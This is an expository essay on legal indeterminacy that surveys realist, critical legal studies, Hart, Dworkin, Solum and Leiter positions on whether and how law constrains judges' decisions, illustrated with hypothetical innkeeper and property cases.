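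The reply is sound, but it can make opinions seem more detached from decisions than they are. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, complains that writers on both sides use "discovery" and "justification" loosely, and divides each into reasons, acts and processes. Discovery includes the considerations that moved the judge, the flash of insight, and the orderly inquiry around it. Justification includes the arguments, the writing that presents them, and the search for them. The same consideration can appear under both headings. For example, a judge might decide for the guest because travellers cannot guard their property at night, and later give that reason in her opinion. She wrote it down after deciding, but she isn't rationalizing, because it is the reason that moved her.

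Anderson objects that Wasserstrom caricatured his opponents. Frank and Dewey both described judges who check a tentative conclusion before adopting it, so some justification already takes place during discovery. The legal theorist Zenon Bankowski made a related point about the vaccine example. Nobody would say the scientist had discovered a cure when he pulled a slip of paper from the hat, because discovering a cure includes showing that it works. If Anderson and Bankowski are right, the important question is how strictly a judge checks a hunch before adopting it.

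### When an opinion "won't write"

The scientist can draw his formula from a hat because the test of the vaccine does not depend on him. Other laboratories can repeat the trial, and a useless formula will fail however much he likes it. Wasserstrom's reply works for law to the extent that writing an opinion tests a judge's decision just as independently.

Judges say that writing out their reasons sometimes changes their minds. American judges talk of an opinion that "won't write", meaning that a judge has reached a conclusion but finds, when setting down the reasons, that they do not hold together, and has to think again. Ralli collects several similar statements. Anthony Kennedy, then a justice of the United States Supreme Court, said in 2005 that judges make quick judgments about cases just as people do about strangers, but must then put the reason into words and check that it is logical,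 fair and in accord with the law. If it fails at any point, he said, they have to start again. Eric Runesson of Sweden's Supreme Court has written that a judge may abandon or adjust a first opinion after testing it against structured reasoning. In a 1996 case, *United States v. Reyes*, a federal appeals court was sure of the answer from the start but wrote at length anyway, partly as a check on "potentially erroneous or simply reflexive intuition".

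If a bad hunch can fail in this way, then a written opinion is some evidence that the hunch was good. How strong that evidence is depends on how often bad hunches fail, and experiments are a better guide to that than judges' recollections, which are a poor one. Kent wrote in his letter that a technical rule might embarrass him "once in a while", which suggests that the law seldom stopped him from reaching the result he had already chosen. Hutcheson wrote that a judge feels uncomfortable without a category that will at least "semblably" support his view, but a good deal of bad reasoning could meet that standard.

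A more serious difficulty arises when the judge could have written an equally good opinion for the other side, as in the bicycle case. If her hunch favours the guest, she writes an opinion for the guest, finds that it holds together, and feels reassured. But if her hunch had favoured the inn, she would have written the opposite opinion and felt just as reassured. Her success in writing the opinion shows that the law permits her result, but it gives her no reason to prefer that result to the alternative.

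Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher who supported Wasserstrom's distinction, accepted that opposed rulings can each follow logically from a rule and the facts, as Anderson explains. He therefore required a further stage, in which the judge compares the rival rulings directly. One ruling may have worse consequences or fit badly with the rest of the law. In the bicycle case, a judge might ask whether inns or guests can prevent theft more cheaply, and how the law treats other people who look after property. If one ruling is clearly better, it is justified however the judge first thought of it. But if the comparison ends in a tie, or depends on how much weight the judge happens to give to the convenience of travellers, she is still deciding by hunch, and the origin of the hunch matters again.

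A judge can apply a version of this test alone by trying to write the best opinion for the losing side. On a court with several judges, a dissenter may write that opinion for her, as Gray did in the Palmer case. Hutcheson sat alone in his patent case. By his own account, no objective criteria could settle such disputes, and experts swore to both answers. He could probably have "bewordled" an opinion for the other party just as well.

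Wasserstrom's distinction also does little to address the danger Frank saw in fact-finding. A judge who believes the guest only because he dislikes the porter can still write an opinion that follows perfectly from her story. A reader of the opinion cannot test that story the way other laboratories can repeat the vaccine trial.

Checking whether each opinion is justified also cannot reveal a bias that runs through many of them. Suppose a judge hears a hundred close disputes between landlords and tenants, each of which could properly be decided either way, and finds for the landlord every time. Even if all hundred opinions are sound, tenants could still fairly complain about what moved the judge to decide as he did.

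Philosophers disagree about how much it matters how someone reached a decision. Silveira contrasts Joseph Raz with Ronald Dworkin on this point. Raz held that it is enough to do what the reasons require, even by luck. Dworkin argued in his last book that, when people disagree deeply about a moral question, we should ask whether someone reached a decision responsibly. Raz's standard is easy to apply when there is an independent way to tell which answer is right. When there isn't, an outsider may have to rely mostly on how carefully the decision was made. Silveira adds that Dworkin gives little guidance on how to assess this.

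### Trained intuition and prejudice

Hutcheson wrote about hunches as a skill, while Frank often wrote about them as symptoms. Each was probably right about some hunches, so a judge would want to know which kind hers is.

Ralli reviews modern psychologists' simple account of expert intuition. Herbert Simon held that it is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored, and that information provides the answer. Gary Klein studied firefighters and found that under time pressure they recognize a familiar kind of fire and take the first workable course of action that comes to mind, without comparing options. Gerd Gigerenzer defines an intuition as a feeling, based on long experience, that appears quickly and for reasons the person is not conscious of.

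Ralli thinks this account fits chess and firefighting better than hard cases. Hutcheson decided familiar cases by rule of thumb and kept his hunches for cases those rules could not settle. Ralli traces Hutcheson's account back, through Cardozo and the political scientist Graham Wallas, to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In 1908 Poincaré described mathematical discovery as a period of hard conscious work that seems to fail, a rest during which the mind keeps working unconsciously, a sudden idea, and a second period of conscious work to verify it. The idea arrives with a feeling of certainty, but Poincaré warned that wrong ideas can bring the same feeling and that the sudden idea is only ever a starting point.

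Ralli therefore describes good intuition as a locator that shows people where to work without giving them the solution. It is "often wrong, but in the right place", a phrase Ralli admits is slightly exaggerated. For example, one physician's patient met the criteria for major depression but did not fit the usual pattern. The physician's sense that something was wrong with the story was not a diagnosis, but it was a good reason to keep looking.

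This suggests one way to tell skill from prejudice, though Ralli largely sets aside the problem of separating intuition from desire. If the judge has a hunch that something is odd about the porter's story, she can go back to the evidence and may find that she was mistaken. A hunch that the guest ought to win gives her nothing to investigate, and a dislike of innkeepers would also produce it. She can ask whether she would feel the same if the parties changed places or if the guest were less likeable, but her answer may be unreliable because, by Frank's account, she will not know about many of her biases.

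People learn more from experience when they find out about their mistakes. A firefighter soon sees whether the fire is going out. A judge who misunderstands a statute may be corrected by a higher court, but one who believes the wrong witness will usually never find out. So after eleven years, a judge's intuition about legal questions may deserve considerable trust, even if the judge has become very little better at telling who is lying. Hutcheson wrote in his eleventh year as a judge that the best liars still made excellent witnesses. He relied on his hunch to see through them, but he did not explain how he knew it had worked.

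## What did critical legal studies add to the realist case?

The realists thought they knew where a judge should look when doctrine left a case open. Oliphant recommended research into how business works, and Llewellyn trusted a good court to see the sensible result. Critical legal scholars replied that people who disagree about politics will also disagree about what is sensible. According to *Ronald Dworkin and Duncan Kennedy* (2019), Kennedy remarked that his movement, critical legal studies, did to policy analysis what the realists had done to legal doctrine.

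In *What CLS Meant by the Indeterminacy Thesis* (2023), Rasulov distinguishes two arguments that critical scholars made for the openness of law. Some argued that the law's own concepts and principles are open. Others, including Kennedy and Peter Gabel, described openness as something lawyers experience while working on a case.

### Arguments in matched pairs

Suppose a nearly new tyre bursts on a delivery van, and the van wrecks a garden wall. The driver was not careless. If no precedent covers the accident, the court has to choose a rule, and lawyers will offer it stock arguments on both sides.

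| Opposed principles | For the driver | For the owner of the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom and security | People should be able to go about their business without paying for accidents they could not have prevented. | People should be able to count on their property staying intact, even if whoever damages it meant no harm. |
| Individualism and altruism | Owners can look after their own interests by insuring their walls. | Someone who drives for profit should share the losses that the driving imposes on others. |
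| Standards and rules | A standard of reasonable care lets a court do justice in each case. | A flat rule that whoever causes the damage pays is cheap to apply and easy to plan around. |

Kennedy called such stock arguments "argument bites" and wrote that they come in opposed pairs. In his 1976 article, *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, he also connected the pairs with each other, arguing that individualists tend to prefer rules and altruists standards. This can only be a tendency, since in the van case the flat rule suits the altruist.

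If a court sides with the driver and rules that people must pay only when they were careless, the same arguments will soon come up again. A second driver might do his best but have hopelessly slow reactions. He can argue that people should not have to pay for what they could not help, and the owner of the wall can again appeal to security. American courts have generally required carelessness in ordinary road accidents, which favours freedom. But they have judged carelessness by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the driver was incapable of it, which favours security. Kennedy wrote that the outcomes of such conflicts "form a patchwork, rather than following straight lines".

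Kennedy used this point against MacCormick, who had argued that the law makes disputes more manageable by fixing rules, because people then argue only about how to interpret the rule, not about pure principle. In *A Left Phenomenological Critique of the Hart/Kelsen Theory of Legal Interpretation* (2007), Kennedy replied that the same arguments of principle return at every level of detail, and that a narrow question can have large political stakes.

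Ronald Dworkin disagreed about the principles themselves. He warned against a "lazy conclusion that political values must conflict", and thought that, best understood, they may support each other. A follower of Dworkin could say that both rules about drivers express one idea, that everyone owes everyone else ordinary care and nothing more. That is a respectable defence of the patchwork, but anyone who thinks it unfair to blame the slow driver for his reflexes will not accept it.

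The table also does not show that its two columns carry equal weight, because one can list considerations for and against almost any decision, even one with an obvious answer. Kennedy needs the further claim that nothing in the law fixes the weights. The patchwork supports this claim, because courts seem to have weighed freedom and security differently on neighbouring questions without saying why.

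Critical scholars made a similar argument about concepts such as consent. A contract does not bind someone who signed it under duress. Suppose a builder threatens to abandon a half-finished job unless the customer agrees to pay more, and she agrees because the delay would ruin her. She chose the least bad option, as most people do when they sign a contract. To decide whether she really consented, a court needs a view about which kinds of pressure are fair, which the word "consent" does not provide. Rasulov traces this line of thought to realists such as Robert Hale, who wrote on coercion. He also quotes Mark Tushnet's version, that deriving a particular outcome from an abstract right such as autonomy requires assuming social arrangements that another believer in autonomy might reject.

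### The judge and the bus drivers

In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication*, Kennedy (1986) imagined himself as a judge deciding a case where the law seemed to conflict with "how-I-want-to-come-out", and described what he would do. The realists had mostly left this kind of first-person account to judges.

Hogan (2015) retells the story in *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation*. Union bus drivers on strike in Boston lie down in front of buses operated by non-union drivers, and the company asks for an injunction, a court order to stop them. At first the law looks clear, because a rule forbids striking workers to interfere with the owner's means of production. The judge thinks granting the injunction would be unjust and looks for a legal way to avoid it. He feels free when he realizes that he might treat the protest as speech under the First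 Amendment. Then he panics, because he sees that he has started to undermine the rule itself, when he had only been trying to deny one injunction. He also remembers that he swore to uphold the law, and that if he justifies his decision badly, other lawyers will condemn it and he will have less authority in later cases.

In his 2007 essay, Kennedy called what this judge is doing legal "work". The judge begins with an impression of what the law requires and uses accepted techniques to try to change that impression. He may find an exception, bring the case under a different rule, or show that a seemingly fixed rule leaves him a choice. The legal materials limit him as a medium limits anyone who works in it, and he may fail. If he runs out of time and ideas and the rule still seems to require the injunction, Kennedy considers the rule determinate in that case, and he thinks "determinate" can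 mean nothing more than this.

Kennedy was arguing against the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Hans Kelsen, who held that a rule has clear applications and doubtful ones. He agreed that law is sometimes determinate and sometimes not, but denied that this is a property of the rule by itself. In his view, it results from a person working with the rule, with a certain amount of time, skill and motivation, and we cannot know what the rule is like apart from such work. He therefore thought it meaningless to say that the vast majority of cases have clear answers without saying how hard anyone has tried to unsettle those answers.

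This lets Kennedy explain why many cases are easy to predict. In an ordinary murder trial, once the court has found the facts, often nobody thinks of reinterpreting the law of murder. In other cases, a rule may seem secure because nobody with the power to decide wants to change it. Kennedy thought nearly all judges in capitalist countries are moderates of the left or right, so rules that only a radical would attack go unchallenged in court.

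Hogan objects that the bus story fits Hart's and Kelsen's theories better than Kennedy's. The judge starts with a clear impression of what the rule requires, and the simplest explanation is that the rule is clear. He must understand the rule before he can reinterpret it. Hogan adds that a law student, a clerk and a law firm partner experience the law differently, so we cannot learn what legal interpretation is from one person's experience.

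The first part of this objection is too quick. A first impression can be wrong, and, as Kennedy points out, most lawyers would think it irresponsible for a judge to stick to one after hearing of another possible reading. But Hogan has found a real weakness in Kennedy's argument. One lawyer may fail to get around a rule for lack of skill, but when many able lawyers with strong reasons to succeed have failed over a long period, it's reasonable to conclude that the rule is clear. Kennedy can fairly answer that few people have tried to get around some rules.

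Kennedy was a professor imagining a judge's work. In *A Constitutional Judge at Work*, Almeida Ribeiro (2024) describes his own work as a judge, written while he was vice-president of Portugal's Constitutional Court. He uses Kennedy's terms and reports the same experience of both freedom and constraint. The essay shows that a serving judge can recognize himself in Kennedy's account, but it is weak evidence that judges in general do, since he wrote it for a volume in Kennedy's honour.

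### Singer and the argument for socialism

Joseph Singer argued more broadly in *The Player and the Cards* (1984) that legal reasoning does not by itself lead fair-minded people to particular results. If he was right, two honest and competent judges can reason well from the same materials and still reach different results, and when judges do agree, something besides the reasoning must explain why.

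Yablon (1985), in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, quotes Unger's remark that thoughtful lawyers are uneasy to find that they can argue "too well or too easily for too many conflicting solutions". Yet lawyers also earn their living by telling clients, often correctly, who will win. Yablon thought both observations are true, even of the same case. He cites an argument Singer constructed to show that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, requires socialism. A lawyer can build such an argument from accepted legal materials and still be virtually certain that no court will adopt it.

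A formalist would say that courts would reject the argument because it is bad, while Singer's defenders would say that judges reject it because they are not socialists. We would expect judges to be unanimous on either view, so their unanimity can't settle the matter. To make his case, Singer would have to show that the argument is as good by legal standards as the arguments against it, not just that it can be written in legal language.

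Yablon proposed that scholars stop treating the thesis as a claim about prediction. Total rainfall in the United States varies little from year to year, so the 1984 figure is a good guide to the 1985 figure, but one year's rain does not cause the next year's. Doctrine might likewise help lawyers predict decisions without explaining them. Yablon noted that to predict a federal trial judge's ruling, he would look first at that judge's recent decisions, then at those of the appeals court likely to review the case, and then at those of colleagues the judge probably knew. Supreme Court decisions, the highest authority in doctrine, might come fourth.

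Yablon reads the critical scholars as holding that doctrine never adequately explains a result. That claim extends to every case the causal question Hutcheson and Frank had raised about opinions. But Yablon uses "cause" very strictly, to mean that one thing causes another only if the second invariably follows the first. Few explanations of human action meet that standard, and neither a judge's politics nor a hunch would meet it.

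### A puzzle about addition

Anthony D'Amato, a law professor, used a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke to defend the most extreme version of the thesis in 1990. Kripke had published the puzzle in 1982 as an interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, ⊕, defined as follows:

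- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

If so, you should have answered 5. All your past sums fit ⊕ as well as they fit addition, so they cannot show which one you meant. Saying that you were following a rule, such as counting out both heaps together, doesn't settle the question, because you learned "count" from a limited number of examples too, and the sceptic can reinterpret that word in the same way. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what you meant, and so nothing that makes 125 the right answer.

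The puzzle applies equally to a rule against vehicles in a park. However many cars the police have turned away, their practice is consistent with a rule that stops applying tomorrow. Pannier (2000), in *D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy*, sets out D'Amato's use of the puzzle as a short argument. If any legal outcome is ever incorrect, then words must have a core meaning that nobody can reasonably dispute. Words have no such core, so every outcome is as correct as every other. Pannier points out that "correct" then loses its ordinary meaning, as it would in a game where every move is allowed. If a prisoner asked whether the law really required his execution, the answer would have to be that the law never requires anything.

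Pannier accepts a qualified form of the first premise, that at least some words have clear instances, and argues that Kripke's puzzle fails to establish the second. But one can resist D'Amato without solving the puzzle. Kripke's example was a sum, so if the puzzle rules out right answers in law, it also rules them out in arithmetic, and hardly anyone will give up 68 + 57 = 125. Whatever justifies calling that answer correct, perhaps only the settled agreement of people who can add, should also justify calling a family car a vehicle. The puzzle therefore shows no defect peculiar to law. It also applies equally to every case, so it can't help lawyers identify which cases are open or explain why a case about a bicycle is harder than one about a suitcase.

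Kennedy dismissed arguments of this kind, writing that the simple critique from language is often trivial, "as are all other arguments for 'global' indeterminacy".

### Hidden politics and denial

The critical scholars said that politics is often the deciding factor in an open case, and that the judge's opinion hides this. Unger wrote that every stable society depends on redefining "power and preconception as legal right".

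In the van case, if the court requires carelessness for liability, wall owners rather than van operators bear the cost of blameless accidents. A legislature that made this choice would have to defend it in public. But if a judge presents it as following from the meaning of "fault", the wall's owner may never realize that anyone made a choice. Łakomy (2020), in *Critical Jurisprudence of Duncan Kennedy and the Status of the Theory*, explains that for Kennedy the ideal of the rule of law likewise conceals the parties' real interests and the political effects of legal institutions as a whole.

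Morton Horwitz, a legal historian and another founder of the movement, gave a similar account of nineteenth-century American law. According to Moyn's (2024) summary in *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies*, judges early in the century deliberately changed the law to help economic development, for example by removing fairness-based limits on contracts. Lawyers then adopted a formalist style that presented the new rules as the logical content of the law, which disguised how recent the rules were and whom they had helped.

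The motives of Kennedy's judges are harder to detect. In his 2007 essay, he describes a conflict built into their job. When judges see that a rule can be read in more than one way, they have to choose which reading to work towards, and they commonly choose the one they think is just. But people's views about justice are often ideological. Kennedy used "ideology" to mean a controversial idea of justice that supporters regard as good for everyone and opponents regard as a cover for particular interests. Democratic theory reserves choices between ideologies for elected legislators, so judges have to make choices that they are not supposed to make.

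Some judges cope by alternating unpredictably between the liberal and the conservative side, and take this as proof that they belong to neither. Others give each side part of what it wants. Kennedy thought both habits were forms of denial, a term he took from Sigmund and Anna Freud. A judge in denial avoids finding out that politics decided the case, so she can sincerely say that she only applied the law. Asking her will not reveal the role of politics because, unlike a judge who lies about it in her opinion, she does not know about it.

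Frank had also thought that judges deceive themselves, but he blamed a childish longing for certainty. Kennedy's explanation assumes only that a judge's job is awkward, so it is easier to believe. Surprisingly, it led him to think better of an "activist" judge who openly tries to bring the law closer to his idea of justice, provided that the judge works by accepted methods and applies the rule if he fails to change it.

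Kennedy's account is hard to test against what judges say about themselves, because a judge's admission of ideology supports it and her denial can too. A judge who splits the difference may also simply believe that both parties have a point. Testing the account therefore requires evidence from outside the judge's testimony, such as voting records. Kennedy also conceded that ideologies are as full of gaps and conflicts as the law is. An altruist might side with the owner of the wall or with a van driver who can barely pay the rent, so saying that politics decided a case does not yet explain the outcome.

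### What the movement's heirs make of it

Critics came to identify the whole movement with strong indeterminacy, the claim that a judge can justify any result in any case. Solum's *On the Indeterminacy Crisis* (1987) is the best-known attack on that claim. Moyn, a law professor and historian at Yale who wants to revive the movement, finds the focus of these attacks almost comic. He grants that a few members made the claim, but argues that the leading figures held only that law is underdeterminate.

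Kennedy did write that legal thought can produce "plausible rights justifications for almost any result". Readers understandably took this as the strong claim that everything in law is open, despite the words "plausible" and "almost". Unger later blamed Kennedy's wing of the movement for this radical thesis, which he called a dead end, and Łakomy still treats it as the wing's defining view. Moyn thinks Unger may have been unfair, and Kennedy's 2007 essay supports Moyn, because it rejects both the idea that everything in law is open and the idea that there is always a right answer.

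Moyn is more interested in why law regularly favours the powerful, as the critical scholars believed. Some of them called this pattern the "tilt". Lawyers' ability to argue both sides does not explain it, since that might be expected to spread the results evenly. Moyn thinks Horwitz explained the tilt too crudely, by treating law as a mere tool of economic interests, while Kennedy and his followers focused on contradictions and neglected the tilt. He prefers Unger, who held that a society's institutions constrain people heavily but could have developed differently. Unger wanted lawyers to identify principles that play a minor part in existing doctrine and ask what society would look like if they played a major one. He did not expect judges to create that society.

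Moyn also discusses Jack Balkin, a former student of Kennedy's, who suggested that ideology works partly by keeping lawyers from using openings already in the law. In Balkin's terms, an argument that everyone regards as "off the wall" only rarely becomes "on the wall". Singer's argument for socialism would be an example of one that has stayed "off the wall".

Rasulov explains such shifts by the efforts of organized groups. He extends Kennedy's idea of work from the single judge to campaigners, scholars and practising lawyers who spend years trying to make a rule look open or closed. A lone judge cannot do this quickly because old interpretations pile up and get in the way, though people can also forget them or pretend they were never there. Rasulov's example is the economic analysis of law that developed in Chicago. He says its supporters persuaded their followers to carry on as if realism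 had not happened, without ever refuting the realists.

Moyn and Rasulov both address the law-and-political-economy movement, a network of left-leaning legal scholars and students who study how law shapes markets and inequality. The thesis matters to this audience as a guide to what lawyers could change, and much less as a theory of how judges think. Moyn admits that the thesis lacks an important part, since nobody has yet explained in detail how so many separate readings of open-ended law come to favour the same people.

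## How much of the law is really open?

Kennedy agreed with Hart that law is sometimes settled and sometimes not. Philosophers of law have argued mostly about how much is settled and what a judge is doing when the rules don't settle a case.

### Hart's core and edge

Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought that general words typically have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, a feature he called "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Better drafting cannot remove it, because nobody can foresee every situation. Until a case like the toy car arises, the people who wrote the rule have not decided whether they care more about quiet or about children's fun. The judge then has to choose, and Hart accepted that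 judges make law when they do this. Under the innkeeper statute of 1850, a suitcase handed to the porter falls in the core, while the bicycle falls at the edge.

Lon Fuller, who had surveyed the realists in 1934, doubted that words have a core of settled meaning on their own. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the rule against vehicles forbids it. Fuller concluded that a reader always has to consider what a rule is for.

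Schauer's account of rules in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) supports Hart here. Schauer defines a rule as a generalization that people follow even where it serves its purpose badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless older drivers onto it. An official who makes an exception for every careful fifteen-year-old is treating the age limit as a rule of thumb. On this account, the word "vehicles" can plainly cover the truck even if removing the truck would be silly, and whether to apply the rule anyway is a separate question.

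Hart also argued against the popular saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He imagined a game in which the players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, and then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer still has to apply the same rule, so he can get the score wrong even though nobody can overturn him. Hart contrasted this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice. No ruling in that game could be a mistake, and the players could not usefully keep their own count. A few bad rulings do not turn the ordinary game into scorer's discretion, but frequent bad rulings that everyone tolerated eventually would.

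Hart's example shows that a decision can be final without being correct. It does not show how often the scoring rule is clear. Where the rule is unclear, the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

Hart also thought that a judge who decides on a hunch can still be following rules, provided she was already disposed to follow them and they justify her decision. Similarly, a chess player may see a move at once, without thinking of any rule, and still be playing by the rules.

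### Dworkin's best answer

In a 1977 lecture, Hart described two extremes in American thinking about judges. He called the view that judges always make law "the nightmare" and the view that they never do "the noble dream". He counted Ronald Dworkin among those who held the second view.

Dworkin denied that a judge is free to choose, even when the rules do not settle a case. He thought that law also includes the principles behind the rules. To identify them, a judge should ask how well each proposed principle fits the existing statutes and decisions and, if several fit well enough, which of them shows the law in the best moral light. In Dworkin's view, the party this principle favours had a right to win all along. He objected to Hart's account partly because a judge who makes new law punishes the loser for breaking a rule that did not exist at the time.

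In the bicycle case, a judge following Dworkin would look beyond the trunk case to the state's decisions about stables, laundries and warehouses. Suppose those decisions fit the principle that a business is responsible for whatever it invites customers to leave with it. A narrower principle, that the business is responsible only for what its staff have handled, might fit them almost as well. The judge would then ask which principle is fairer to travellers and innkeepers.

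Two judges could do this sincerely and still reach opposite results because they disagree about fairness. Dworkin did not think this refuted him, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. He also thought that anyone who says a hard case has no right answer must argue for that claim, just as someone who favours one side must. *Is there a Naturalistic Alternative?* (2014), an essay on theories of judging, quotes him conceding that a judge "might well be wrong" and should decide hard cases "with humility".

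Dworkin may be right that an answer exists, but a litigant also wants to know whether anyone can identify it. Etchemendy separates the existence of an answer from our ability to identify it when assessing the realists, and argues that their critique justifies only a modest departure from the orthodox view. Leiter's *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995) points out that the more morality a theory like Dworkin's counts as part of the law, the easier it is to contest any particular answer and the harder it is to predict what a court will do. If no one can show which of two careful judges is mistaken, the existence of a right answer does little to constrain either of them.

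### One easy case

The claim that every case is open is easier to test, because a single exception refutes it. Solum made this argument with some simple definitions. For any case, let P be the set of all the outcomes one can imagine a court ordering, however absurd, and let L be the set of outcomes that a court can square with the law. The law is then:

- determinate in that case if L contains exactly one outcome;
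- indeterminate if L = P, so that anything goes;
- underdeterminate if L contains more than one outcome but leaves out some of P.

Solum's wording of the last definition does not actually say "more than one", but without that condition it would also cover determinate cases.

The strong thesis says that in every case, every possible outcome is lawful. Solum replied with a hypothetical lawsuit in which the novelist Gore Vidal sues him for slander over the first paragraph of his article. That paragraph does not slander Vidal, so the only lawful outcome would be a verdict for Solum, and the strong thesis is false.

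Solum returned to the subject in the Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), adding the example of Ben, who spends an afternoon on a beach reading and talking with friends about politics. Ben has not broken the federal law against monopolies. A sceptic could change the story so that Ben plots on the beach to corner a market. But if the sceptic has to add facts to make Ben guilty, then Ben was not guilty on the original facts.

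Some critical scholars argued that cases like these only look easy. For example, the United States Constitution requires a president to be at least thirty-five, but Girardeau Spann suggested that the underlying principle might be maturity, so a court could accept a precocious thirty-four-year-old. Solum answered that the court would still have to reject a very immature eleven-year-old, so L would still be smaller than P. Schauer's account of rules suggests a more direct reply, which is that a court that asked about maturity would have stopped treating the age limit as a rule, rather than found a second meaning in "thirty-five".

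Leiter thinks the easy-case argument proves less than its users suppose. Critical scholars had drawn conclusions about all law from the hard cases people litigate, and their opponents made the same kind of mistake by answering with cases nobody would ever litigate. For example, the fact that an article breaks no antitrust law shows very little about how settled antitrust law is.

Leiter also complains that Solum greatly exaggerates the importance of the difference between indeterminate and underdeterminate cases. If a judge may lawfully decide for either the guest or the inn, she is choosing who wins, and it does little to help the loser that the law rules out other outcomes, such as sending the porter to prison. Solum partly allows for this, because one of his definitions of a hard case is a case in which L includes a victory for each side. The bicycle case is hard in this sense, although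 the law excludes nearly everything in P. A routine speeding case is easy even if the judge may set the fine anywhere within a range.

### Cases that never reach a court

Everyday life provides evidence that much of the law is settled. Drivers stop at red lights, tenants pay their rent, and people who want to leave a house to a friend sign a will in front of two witnesses. These are all applications of law, and hardly anyone argues about them. Like Llewellyn, Schauer warns against judging the power of rules from lawsuits, because people seldom pursue them unless both sides have a plausible argument.

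Solum suggests that legal education encouraged this mistake. American law students learn from collections of appeals, and editors often choose an appeal because the law did not settle it. Many critical scholars went from studying these collections to teaching from them, with perhaps only a short clerkship in between.

Schauer largely agrees with the realists about the cases that do reach court. American authorities conflict so often that judges can usually find some "non-laughable" legal source for the result they want. But he insists that this is a fact about one country's legal materials. A system with fewer conflicting authorities would leave judges less room. Lawmakers can also leave a question open on purpose, as when they tell a judge to decide custody according to "the best interests of the child".

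Schauer cites the First Amendment as evidence that rules can restrain judges. Under it, American courts protect speech by Nazis and Klansmen that they would be far less likely to protect if they weighed each case on its merits. This is good evidence, but not conclusive, because some of those judges may personally believe that Nazis should be free to speak.

Critics who gave up the strong thesis tried to keep a version of it for the cases that matter. David Kairys wrote that legal norms do not lead to particular results on most "important or difficult issues". Solum objected that this claim is trivial if "important" means unsettled, and false if "important" means that people's lives depend on the outcome, because much of the law governing ordinary business is settled and affects nearly everyone. Mark Tushnet suggested looking at the Supreme Court's cases, but the Court mostly chooses unsettled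 cases.

Robert Gordon, another critical scholar, argued that no legal result is necessary, since a change in "the direction of political winds" could reverse it. Solum thought this had some force, but that many easy cases would survive any realistic change in politics. Leiter adds that a case can be easy today even if it may become hard in fifty years.

### Does openness make courts illegitimate?

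Critical scholars cared about open cases largely because of what they seemed to imply about courts' authority. If the law allows either side to win, the judge may be making a choice that, as Kennedy noted, democratic theory reserves for elected legislators. Yet the state will still enforce the judgment, sending officers to collect any money the loser owes.

Ken Kress challenged this argument in a 1989 article also called *Legal Indeterminacy*. He reviewed the main theories of why people ought to obey the law, such as that they have consented to it or have a duty to support just institutions, and found little in them that requires the law to settle every dispute. People can consent to a system they know will sometimes leave the decision to a judge. *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design* (2003) likewise allows for open cases in its minimum condition for legitimacy, which is that laws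 must have grown from procedures, or rest on principles, that are widely recognized as legitimate. The innkeeper could think the bicycle case was wrongly decided and still accept that a fair hearing before an impartial judge was a proper way to decide it.

Jules Coleman and Leiter, in *Determinacy, Objectivity and Authority* (1993), addressed a different worry, that people might not get fair warning of what the state may do to them. They replied that fair warning requires predictable decisions, and decisions can be predictable even where legal reasons would justify more than one outcome. Lawyers know a lot about judges' politics, habits and culture, and combine this informal knowledge with the rules when they advise clients. An innkeeper whose lawyer tells him that the local judges always side with guests can buy insurance.

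But a decision can be predictable and still unfair, as when a judge always favours landlords over tenants. Kress's reply is also limited, because people more easily accept that judges sometimes choose when the judges admit it. But the critical scholars' main charge was that opinions hide the choice.

### Justifying a decision and causing it

Kress and Solum were concerned mostly with what the law justifies, while Frank and Hutcheson had been at least as interested in what causes judges to decide as they do. Leiter calls the first issue rational indeterminacy and the second causal indeterminacy, and he complains in a 1995 article that writers often confuse the two.

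He starts with everything that counts as a legitimate legal reason, including the sources of law, the accepted ways of deriving rules from them and classifying facts, and the reasoning that takes a judge from rules and facts to a decision. The law is rationally indeterminate when these reasons together fail to justify only one outcome, and causally indeterminate when they are not enough to explain the outcome the judge reached. Either can occur without the other, at least in principle.

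Suppose a guest at an inn hands her suitcase to the porter, who loses it. The law requires the inn to pay, but the jury dislikes foreigners and sides with the inn because the guest is foreign. The case is causally indeterminate, because the legal reasons did not produce the decision, but it is not rationally indeterminate, because those reasons justified only one result.

The opposite combination is harder to find. A judge in the bicycle case might have learned only to read precedents loosely. She takes the trunk case to hold that an innkeeper is responsible for whatever a guest brings onto the premises, treats this as binding, and orders the inn to pay. She has no sympathy for either party, and it never occurs to her that she could confine the trunk case to its facts. Legal reasons alone seem to explain her decision, even though the law would have justified either result.

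Leiter would probably say that the explanation is incomplete. He holds that when reasons do not fully justify a belief, something besides the reasons must explain why a person holds it. He compares this to David Hume's view that people cannot fully justify their belief in cause and effect, and hold it out of habit or human nature. In the bicycle case, the judge's training fills that role. The example therefore works only if training in one accepted way of reading precedents counts as part of the legal reasons. Otherwise, every rationally open case is also causally open.

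Even when legal reasons are not enough to cause a decision, other facts may make it certain. If all the judges in a state learned to read precedents loosely, guests with bicycles would always win. According to Leiter, most realists hoped and believed that decisions have such discoverable causes.

This is why Leiter reads the realists as proposing to replace theories of how judges should decide with studies of what actually causes their decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the proposal, a theory that tells a judge she may decide for either side gives her little useful guidance. *Is there a Naturalistic Alternative?* replies that permission to decide A, B or C, but not D, still restricts a judge. That is correct, and the restriction matters to anyone D would harm. But a judge choosing between A and B still needs a reason, and a study of what causes other judges to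 choose A will not show her whether A is the better choice.

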